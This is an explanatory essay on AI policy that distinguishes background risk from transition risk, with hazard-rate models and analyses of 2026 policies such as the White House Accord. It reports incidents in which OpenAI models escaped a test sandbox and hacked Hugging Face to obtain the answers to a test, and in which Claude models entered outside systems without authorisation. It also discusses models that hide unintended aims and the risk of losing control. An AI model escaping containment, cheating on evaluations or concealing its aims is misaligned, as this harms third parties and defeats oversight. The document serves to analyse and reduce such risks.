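# Which AI Policies Lower Ongoing Risk and Which Lower the Risk of a One-Off Transition

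## Background risk and transition risk

Background risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition, and transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another. Much of the literature on global catastrophes calls them state risk and step risk. In AI policy, the distinction matters mainly for timing. Suppose a government can pay either for stronger defences against AI-assisted hacking or for a way to test the next, more capable AI model before its developer deploys it. The defences reduce risk every month they are in place, so each month of delay means another month of higher risk. The test reduces the risk of deploying that model, so it has to be ready by then, but finishing it a year early gains little in itself. A rule that slows AI development affects both risks, because it delays the transition and lengthens the period before it.

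The catastrophes at issue are irreversible harms on a global scale, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

### Where the distinction comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than humans. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, took it up in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), a book about dangers that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Bostrom with the idea, though an older draft also cites a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead.

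An asteroid strike is a clear example of background risk. Unless someone learns to deflect large asteroids, the chance that one will have hit the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* describes the risk as coming from the lack of a defence, and as proportional to the time humanity spends without one. A working deflection system would therefore end the period of risk, even though the asteroids would still be there.

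The clearest example of transition risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, meaning one much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes a spike in risk during or just after that event. Total risk then stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system does what its makers intended and is powerful enough to prevent later catastrophes. The second possibility is optimistic. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of how philosophers discount such dangers, allows that some risk might persist after a successful transition unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

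People often advise dealing with background risks quickly and transition risks carefully, and Andy Fitch put it much like that in a question when he interviewed Ord about *The Precipice*. This is a fair first approximation for asteroids, but it doesn't explain how to be careful with a transition, which is the hard part. AI Impacts compares a transition to a minefield, which is no safer to cross at a run. Waiting at the edge doesn't make it safer either, unless somebody uses the time to find the mines. The EA Forum entry accordingly finds no general presumption for or against postponing a transition. McAleese thinks postponing superintelligence would help because researchers could use the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe,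 and that each further year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point, though he calls both numbers very uncertain.

The EA Forum entry also concludes more broadly that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be background risks, while human-made risks, which are much larger, tend to be transition risks. But whether a risk is natural or human-made does not settle which kind it is. Nuclear war is human-made, and McAleese himself counts it among the risks that build up year by year.

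Both kinds can be put in terms of a hazard rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's model of how a regulator might slow an AI company, defines it as the monthly probability that the catastrophe strikes at a given moment, provided that the world has escaped it until then. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month and the world has reached the first of the month unharmed, the chance of catastrophe before the month is out is about 1 percent. The qualification is there because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once. Hazard accumulates, so that 1 percent a month for a year comes to a chance of about 11 percent. (Gan's catastrophe is narrower than the one defined above: an irreversible loss of human control over AI.)

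In these terms, a steady background risk is a hazard rate that stays above zero, and McAleese's transition is a brief, large spike in that rate. In Gan's model, transition risk instead accrues with each unit of capability gained, so it depends on how far developers advance, not how fast. His model still applies if progress comes as a long series of small advances, which matters because researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will arrive in distinct steps.

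### Two meanings of background risk

Two quite different dangers fit the definition of background risk, and arguments about AI policy go wrong when people mix them up.

One background risk comes from AI systems already in use. Gan argues that a model in use can act against its developer's intentions, and that it has more chances to do so the longer it stays in use. Criminals and hostile states also get more chances to misuse it. The other background risk comes from everything apart from AI, including war, pandemics, asteroids and, on some accounts, ordinary death from age and disease. In the interview with Fitch, Ord is partly referring to this second group when he describes human-made risks rising above a "background of natural risks". These dangers matter to AI policy because safe and very capable AI might reduce them, in which case every year without such AI leaves people more exposed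 to them.

The remedies also differ. Restricting a model already in use, or fixing the software it could attack, reduces the danger from current AI but not from asteroids. Faster progress towards safe advanced AI might eventually help with asteroids and pandemics, but it doesn't protect people from current models.

The danger from causes other than AI is tiny if it consists only of natural events. McAleese uses Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural existential risks combined, including about 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids. Delaying superintelligence by a year would then add 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk and, by McAleese's guess about alignment research, remove one percentage point of AI risk. The reduction is ten thousand times the increase, so delay would still lower the total of these two risks even if his guess were much too high. The risks from war and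 engineered pandemics are much harder to estimate, and including them makes the comparison closer.

*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he too judged in 2014 that the risks of remaining in the world before advanced AI were low compared with the risk of the transition. The notes include an objection from one reader, Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see a vast number of stars but no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so something seems to stop civilisations before they get that far. A runaway AI is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably spread across space itself and be just as visible. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is therefore more likely to be some other danger that comes before AI. The argument doesn't identify that danger, and the obstacle may equally lie far in the past, for instance in the origin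 of life.

Ordinary mortality affects the case for delay far more than asteroids do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine, and he finds that, from their point of view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But deaths from old age are not a catastrophe in the sense used here, because humanity goes on, and Bostrom acknowledges that he has set aside how to minimise existential risk as such. Someone who cares chiefly about the survival of humanity and someone who cares chiefly about people now living can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about how harmful a delay is.

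Under both meanings, standing still carries risk once any risky technology exists, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Economists have often modelled the choice between growth and safety as though standing still were perfectly safe. When it isn't, further progress may bring protective technology sooner, and may also make society rich enough to spend more on safety. A policy of standing still therefore needs an estimate of its own risk, though this does not justify speed in every case.

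From here on, the text says each time whether it means background risk from AI in use or background risk from other causes.

### How developers build and use frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on vast amounts of text and other tasks. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. According to figures Gan cites, training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

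A company divides its compute among serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer, so using more for one leaves less for the others. Models also increasingly do research themselves. When a model speeds up the development of its successor, capabilities can advance faster, leaving less time to check each new model.

Developers first test a new model and use it within the company, a practice known as internal use. They may keep it there for months or never release it. If they do release it, they usually run it on computers they control and sell access, which lets them change or withdraw the model later. In an open-weights release, they instead publish the weights, and anyone with enough compute can run a copy. No one can reliably recall those copies, so any background risk from the model will last as long as people run it.

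An incident in July 2026 showed why internal use matters. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it never meant to release. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The damage was far from catastrophic, but a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the prototype.

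### The policies to compare

Seven kinds of policy come up again and again in debates over frontier AI:

- Incident reporting obliges developers to tell a public authority when a model causes serious harm or comes close to it.
- Defensive measures make society harder to hurt, for example through quicker repair of insecure software or better detection of new diseases.
- Licensing is a legal requirement to get approval before training, using or releasing a model.
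- Staged deployment means giving a model to successively larger groups, or giving it wider powers, with checks between the stages.
- Compute monitoring tracks who holds large quantities of AI chips and what they use them for.
- Treaties commit several countries to common limits on AI development, ideally with a way to verify that each one keeps to them.
- A pause temporarily halts the raising of frontier capability, while existing models may stay in use.

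### The question in 2026

This was mostly a topic for philosophers until July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies made it a practical one by publishing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

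They are not asking for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they do not want a pause but would like the option later.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by August 2. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, both signed, and both companies endorsed the text. thezvi quotes an early tally in which roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The list is therefore weak evidence of what the average employee thinks, but it matters because so many of the people who run the research signed it.

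Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter within a week and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI described the recent misbehaviour of AI agents as "a warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

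The statement doesn't specify which risk the extra time is supposed to lower. Its signatories want the option of more time to deal with "emerging risks", improve security and tighten oversight, which could refer to present models, future ones, or both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was referring to present and near-term dangers when he said, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that society may need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the companies, was thinking of the transition. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he doubts that security measures or oversight would help at all against a self-improving superintelligence.

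The two aims can also conflict. In Gan's model, slowing down spreads the same gain in capability over more months. This adds months of background risk from AI in use, and it does not change the transition risk unless developers use the time to learn how to make the next model safer.

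## How the two risks add up over time

A danger per month and a one-off probability are in different units, which makes it hard to compare a policy that lowers one with a policy that lowers the other. Converting both into cumulative hazard, H, solves the problem, because hazards simply add. Background risk contributes its hazard rate for each month the condition lasts, and each transition contributes one further term:

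H = sum of (hazard rate × months) + sum of −ln(1 − p) over all transitions

Here p is the probability that a given transition ends in catastrophe, provided the world reaches it unharmed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The logarithm keeps the two lines consistent, so P equals p when there is a single transition and no background risk. It makes little difference for small risks. A transition with a 5 percent risk contributes 0.0513 and one with a 10 percent risk contributes 0.1054, but one with a 50 percent risk contributes 0.693.

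In the earlier example, a risk of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386. The gap between H and P widens as the danger grows, because later months count toward P only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

Gan's main scenario shows how much a hazard rate can differ from the corresponding probability. It follows AI from the point where it automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Without regulation, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of losing control. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as assumptions, not estimates. By the end, the hazard rate has climbed to 1.20 a month. If it stayed at that level for a whole month, the probability of losing control during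 that month would be about 70 percent, not 120 percent.

Gan also assumes that half of the 1.386 is background risk from AI in use and half is transition risk. Eliminating either half would lower the probability from 75 to 50 percent, a drop of 25 points. Eliminating the other half as well would lower it from 50 percent to zero, a further drop of 50 points. The same cut in H lowers the probability by more percentage points when less other risk remains, so a policy's effect in points depends on the other risks.

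### A worked example

In this example, background risk from all causes is 0.2 percent a month for 60 months, and the world goes through two transitions in that time, with risks of 5 and 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative and not taken from any forecast. Background risk contributes 0.12 to H and the transitions contribute 0.157, so H is 0.277 and the probability of catastrophe is 24.2 percent. Adding the percentages directly (12, 5 and 10) would give 27 percent.

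Halving the monthly rate, from 0.2 percent to 0.1, lowers the probability to 19.5 percent. Halving the risk of the larger transition, from 10 percent to 5, lowers it to 20.0 percent. The two policies are almost equally good because the monthly risk, though much smaller, accumulates over 60 months. Over a shorter period, halving the risk of the larger transition is the better policy. If the same two transitions came within 30 months, it would leave a risk of 15.0 percent, compared with 17.0 percent from halving the monthly rate.

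Anyone unsure about the inputs should calculate P for each plausible set and average the results. If H is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.386, the probability of catastrophe is about 42 percent, whereas putting the average H into the formula would give 52 percent.

The sum also works for a long series of small advances, as in Gan's model. Each level of capability adds its hazard rate times the months spent at that level, plus a fixed amount for the advance itself.

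### What faster progress does to background risk

In the worked example, fitting both transitions into 30 months instead of 60 lowers the risk from 24.2 percent to 19.5 percent, the same reduction as halving the monthly rate. This is the basic argument for speed, and it holds only if hurrying doesn't make the transitions more dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop the argument in general form. The December 2024 version of their paper starts from a model with no transition risk. A single number represents the world's overall level of technology, and the hazard rate of a human-made catastrophe depends only on that number. The rate therefore combines background risk from AI in use with background risk from sources such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

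They add up the hazard rate over time, then regroup the sum by level of technology. The faster technology advances, the less time the world spends at each level, so each level contributes its hazard rate divided by the speed of progress at that level. A level with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a month contributes 0.024 if it lasts a year. At twice the speed, it lasts six months and contributes 0.012. Faster progress also reduces the contribution of levels more dangerous than today's, because the world would have passed through them anyway.

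Faster progress can therefore raise the hazard rate now but lower the total risk over time, and people living through it might notice only the increase. The near term still matters, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in slides for a January 2025 talk that concern for it can be a reason to slow technology down.

The argument also depends on there being safe levels of technology more advanced than today's. A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years and near certainty over 10,000, so humanity can survive indefinitely only if the rate keeps falling towards zero, and falls fast enough. If it never does, catastrophe is certain, and temporarily speeding up technological progress can't change that. Stopping progress for ever would also make catastrophe certain, because the rate would not keep falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine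 a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower for a while, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. A pause of a year or two, however, adds only the hazard rate times its length to the total risk.

They expect safer levels ahead because people will be richer. In their second model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky production method or paying for disease surveillance. An idealised planner decides how much to give up. While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rate climbs. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the rate eventually falls. Expecting faster growth also leads the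 planner to spend more on safety today, because a richer future is more worth protecting.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use to describe pollution that rises and then falls as countries develop. With this curve, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. The parameter gamma measures how quickly that happens. It has to be above 1, and they set it at 1.5.

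They illustrate the model with a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The rate rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. If technology instead jumps ahead ten years overnight, the world skips a decade in which the rate would have risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent a year. This lowers H by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

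That is a modest gain for a decade of progress. H from today onwards is about 0.43 in the simulation, and the skipped years account for little of it. For the first fifteen years after the leap, the world is in more danger than it would have been without it, with an H of about 0.021 instead of 0.017. The simulation also assumes that the leap itself carries no risk. McAleese guessed that one year of delay before superintelligence would lower the risk by a percentage point. Both numbers are rough, but if preparation reduces transition risk by close to that much, it matters far more than the background risk avoided by hurrying.

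### When speed itself adds to the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner next let the hazard rate depend on how fast technology advances as well as how far it has got. They make the rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. Two effects now compete, because faster progress raises the hazard rate at each level but shortens the time spent there. The outcome of doubling the speed depends on the power:

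| Power on speed | Hazard rate at each level | Time at each level | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halves | halves |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | halves | falls by 29% |
| 1 | doubles | halves | unchanged |
| 2 | quadruples | halves | doubles |

If the power is 0, all the risk is background risk. If it is 1, each experiment carries a fixed risk, however many run at once. If it is above 1, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, which could be true of frontier models if the same few people have to check them all. The paper doesn't estimate the power for AI, although the direction of the effect depends on it.

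In the economist Charles Jones's models, the power is 1. In his 2016 model, he compares technological development to Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger, not on how long they wait between pulls. If every doubling of technology carried a 1 percent risk, ten doublings would carry a combined risk of 9.6 percent whether they took ten years or a hundred.

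*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks under what conditions society should continue rapid progress in AI or stop it. The Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance's notes on an earlier talk by Jones (2023) describe a simple version of the model. A planner chooses how intensively to use AI, which can be thought of as a number of years of use. More use makes consumption grow faster and extinction more likely. The planner picks the amount that maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by the benefit people get from consumption.

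Jones's planner therefore decides how far to go, and speed does not affect the risk. Stopping for good lowers the risk because the later experiments never happen, but postponing them does not. According to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

In Gan's formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), background risk from AI in use accrues at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast capability grows (a power of 0), while transition risk accrues in proportion to that speed (a power of 1). Slowing down therefore lowers the total only if enough safety knowledge builds up in the extra time. During a pause, transition risk stops accruing, but background risk continues at the level where capability stopped and declines as researchers learn more. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual scale cuts the hazard at every later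 capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. That figure follows from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured the real one.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress leads the planner to spend more on safety at the time, so a brief acceleration may lower total risk even when the power is above 1. The threshold stays at 1 until the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, which happens around 2049 in the simulation. It then rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to safety policy. With the simulation's values, the higher threshold is 5.

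Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula exaggerates the effect because, in it, one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can protect that broadly, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

In the earlier abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that faster progress raises risk only if policy fails badly or speed is itself a danger. The abstract of the December 23, 2025 version instead emphasises the growth rate that minimises risk, which they find is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they get richer only by accepting more risk.

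2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes an explanation of why the safest speed can be finite. If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, as it does with an exponent above 1, faster growth adds transition risk but shortens exposure to background risk. The safest speed balances the two, and it stays above zero as long as any background risk remains.

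The passage doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". It rules out stopping forever as the safest course, and it means that progress can be too fast. It doesn't establish whether frontier AI is now advancing faster or slower than the safest speed.

### When technologies advance unevenly

These results assume that all technologies speed up together, including both vaccines and methods for engineering diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to show how much the results depend on this assumption. In their example, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. The second factor represents improving safety measures, and it falls at the same rate however fast technology advances.

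If technology grows in line with (1 + t) to the power of 0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t) to the power of −1.5. This adds up to an H of 2 over the whole future, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If technology instead grows faster, in line with (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the hazard rate becomes (1 + t) to the power of −0.5. This rate still falls forever, but so slowly that H grows without limit and the chance of survival drops to zero.

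The example is artificial, but it resembles the worry behind "Pacing the Frontier". Faster AI research may do little to speed up improvements in laws and oversight bodies. Safety research might keep up better. Gan cites Dario Amodei's argument that safety researchers now get much more done, because they can work with far better models than they once had.

There are economic reasons to expect uneven progress. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician Andrew Leigh argues that companies profit from new capabilities even when these are dangerous, while much of the benefit of defences goes to rivals and future generations, so markets left alone will produce too little defence. He reads Trammell and Aschenbrenner as showing that growth can raise or lower the risk, depending on how it affects protection.

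Developers can also change the mix of research without changing the speed of AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional, whereas a developer can move compute between uses. In his scenario, moving some compute from customers to safety research, mostly in the early months, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Every new capability still arrives on its original date, but customers get poorer service.

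The benefits that come through wealth also depend on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the planner balances consumption against safety optimally, though the planner may care little about the distant future. They acknowledge that bad policy could shrink or reverse the gains, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the real response to existential risk is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think slowing down would lower total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. The competition that "Pacing the Frontier" describes might produce such a failure.

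Even so, the paper leaves room for regulating AI. One of its main arguments for growth is that growth brings strict regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to slowing technology across the board, but support well-targeted measures that do little to slow general progress. Licensing the training of frontier models would fit that description as long as most other research can go ahead without those models. But the more medicine and other fields rely on frontier models, the more a limit on them would slow progress in general.

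## How to tell which risk a policy lowers

Many AI policies contain measures against both background risk and transition risk, so a reader has to take a policy apart before sorting it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the threat: misuse, loss of control, seizure of power or accident.
2. Split the policy into its separate provisions.
3. For each provision, find the quantity it changes: the hazard rate, the time exposed, the danger of each transition, the number of transitions, or the stock of safety knowledge.
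4. Check the result with two questions. The standstill question is whether the provision would still lower risk if no stronger model were ever trained. The day-after question is whether it would still lower risk if its effect ended the day after the next stronger model came into use.
5. Look for a side effect on the other risk.

In this section, background risk means the risk from AI in use.

### Threats and provisions

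Misuse means that people deliberately use a model to do harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Loss of control means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and nobody can stop it. In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI to permanently take over one or more countries. An accident happens when a system fails where failure is catastrophic, such as in the command of nuclear weapons. It does not require a malicious person or a model with aims of its own.

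Which risk a policy lowers can depend on the threat. Suppose a rule requires a developer to keep its strongest model inside the company. The rule lowers the background risk of misuse by outsiders for as long as it applies. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the company's staff still use the model and may use it to build its successor. It may even make a seizure of power more likely, because it gives the few people with access an advantage over everyone else.

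Splitting a policy into its provisions can reveal some that its usual description leaves out. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) discusses an unpublished federal framework for new frontier models, which reportedly includes a 30-day government review. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees could make only limited use of it. The evaluation concerns the transition to a new model, while the secure environment makes theft less likely. The limit on employees lasts only 30 days, but it reduces internal use, which many earlier proposals neglected. Labeling the whole framework "testing before release" would leave that limit out.

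Provisions can also depend on one another. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, describes the blueprint's obligations as "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Third-party audits, for example, rely on earlier steps. A duty to audit evaluations of a severe risk lowers no risk until there is agreement on how to evaluate it.

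### Which quantity a provision changes

In Gan's model, the hazard rate at any moment is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the background risk per month at the current level of capability, k is the transition risk per unit of capability gained, v is the speed at which capability grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. (Both h and k are the values before safety knowledge reduces them.) Adding 0.69 to S halves both risks. A provision can lower the total, H, in five ways:

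| Quantity | Example of a provision | Risk it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | Blocking requests for help with pathogens | Background |
| Time exposed | Withdrawing a dangerous model early | Background |
| Danger of each transition | Testing a new model before staff may use it | Transition |
| Number of transitions | Banning training above a set capability | Transition |
| Safety knowledge | Reserving compute for published safety research | Both |

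Making fewer transitions doesn't lower transition risk if each one is proportionally larger. A developer that skips every second model and makes each advance twice as big gets the same gain in capability and, in Gan's model, the same transition risk. Safety knowledge lowers both risks only if it carries over to later models. A filter designed around one model's specific weaknesses lowers that model's hazard rate but may be useless for its successor.

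Some rules change several quantities at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's example of "compute floors", which would make developers devote at least 70 percent of their compute to customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research. The paper's formulas imply that raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. The two minimums leave at most 5 percent of compute for making models more capable, compared with 50 percent in the paper's main scenario, so that scenario lengthens from 18 months to about 33. An assessment of the rule has to count both the faster growth in safety knowledge and the slower progress in capabilities.

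A rule's stated target may also differ from what it changes in practice. For example, Gan studies a cap on the hazard rate itself. When the cap binds, the developer slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the freed compute into safety research, so the cap lowers the hazard by slowing progress and adding to the stock of knowledge. The cap also requires outside assessors to estimate the hazard. Compute floors are easier to enforce, because the regulator checks how the company classifies its compute and whether it publishes its safety research.

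### Using the check questions

Repairing insecure software passes the standstill question. Criminals can attack that software with today's models, so the repairs would be worth making even if AI never improved again. Testing the next model before release fails the standstill question, because there would be no next model to test. It passes the day-after question, because its benefit comes from catching a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

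Answering the day-after question means judging whether most of a policy's benefit would survive the cut-off, because software repairs also do some good in the weeks before the next model arrives. The cut-off may be too early if a new model's danger emerges slowly, for example if the model behaves well for months before acting on an aim that its developer failed to detect. In that case, it makes sense to move the cut-off to the date by which the developer could expect to have found such a flaw.

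For safety knowledge, the answer to both questions is usually yes, since it helps people supervise present models and prepare the next one. If both answers are no, a provision probably lowers no risk by itself. A public register of frontier models is an example, unless somebody uses it to decide which models to restrict.

### Side effects on the other risk

The compute floors add about 15 months to the period before AI outperforms top experts. At an illustrative background risk of 0.2 percent a month, those months would add 0.03 to H, and the extra safety knowledge would have to outweigh that increase.

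A policy that lowers one risk can also raise the other. If a regulator requires much closer monitoring of models in use, a company may assign the work to the specialists who test its next model. Background risk falls, but the next transition becomes more dangerous unless the company hires more people. The 30-day limit on employees' access creates a similar problem because it also applies to safety researchers. Exempting them would preserve their work but allow somewhat more internal use.

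### The White House Accord, layer by layer

President Donald Trump and leaders of Nvidia, xAI, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" here means AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

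The signatories name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which mostly concern misuse. They also promise to monitor alignment, which concerns loss of control. They promise to prevent unintended hacking too, which could be an accident or an early sign of loss of control. The accord doesn't mention a seizure of power, for instance by executives with private access to a company's best model.

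The internal controls layer has two provisions. Companies promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). They also promise to keep their models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways".

The promise about hacking lowers the hazard rate if companies keep it. It passes the standstill question because present models already break into systems. Mascellino links the promise to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The promise isn't limited to released models, so it should also cover a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face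 incident.

Monitoring is harder to classify because it can lower either risk. It lowers background risk if staff restrict a deployed model that misbehaves, and it can lower transition risk if the company holds back a model that looks dangerous during training. The signatories promise to resolve problems promptly, but they don't specify any finding that would require them to stop training or delay a model's use. The accord therefore protects more firmly against background risk than against transition risk.

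**The checking team.** An internal team has to make sure that the controls work and that "any issues are remediated". By making the controls more reliable, the team changes the same quantities that they do. Suppose the controls halve the hazard rate when they work, but work only 60 percent of the time. On average, they cut background risk by 30 percent. If the team gets them working 90 percent of the time, the cut grows to 45 percent, and the extra 15 points are due to the team. If the controls were useless even when they worked as designed, the team would not lower the risk by making them more reliable.

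**The outside auditor.** Each company must also find an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls work as intended. Unlike the checking team and the board committee, the auditor has no stated role in getting faults fixed. As Gan points out, companies don't have to publish the results, so customers or legislators may never put pressure on them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, though her own firm sells such assessments. The audit provides information about both risks, but how much it lowers either depends on what the company does with that information.

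An independent **board committee** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must also ensure that the company fixes the problems they find, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Directors can overrule managers, so this layer is the most likely to act on an audit that finds problems.

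The timing of the committee's meetings partly determines which risk it lowers. A committee that reads reports every quarter can correct persistent faults in models already in use, which lowers background risk. To lower transition risk, it needs the report on a new model before staff start using that model, but the accord doesn't set a deadline for delivering the report.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If they use those meetings to share what they learn about testing and supervising models, every company could learn more about safety, which would lower both risks. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the layers into law later. A law would make companies more likely to keep their promises, but it would not change which risks those promises address.

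The accord does not limit how fast or how far development goes, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race between companies.

### Common mistakes

Classifying a policy by its name, as people often do, can be misleading. "Export controls" sounds like a policy for keeping technology away from foreign rivals, but when the Trump administration applied them to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, the company had to withdraw the models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. That measure served to lower the background risk of misuse for as long as the models stayed off the market. Similarly, the federal review framework is called voluntary, but a developer that has seen the government remove a competitor's models may not feel free to refuse. If so, the framework could work much like licensing.

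The word "pause" covers different policies too. Gan distinguishes a pause in which all compute serves customers from one in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. He assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so some of it continues even in the customers-only pause. By his formulas, a year of the customers-only pause would reduce the hazard at later capability levels to about 60 percent of what it would otherwise have been, and a year of the pause with extra safety research would reduce it to about 11 percent.

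Another mistake is to overlook that information lowers risk only when it changes what someone does. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the company uses it without checking. An evaluation would detect the danger in 80 percent of the cases where it exists, and the company would hold the model back in half of the cases detected. The evaluation then lowers the transition risk from 10 to 6 percent. If the company would use the model regardless of the result, the risk stays at 10 percent, however accurate the evaluation is.

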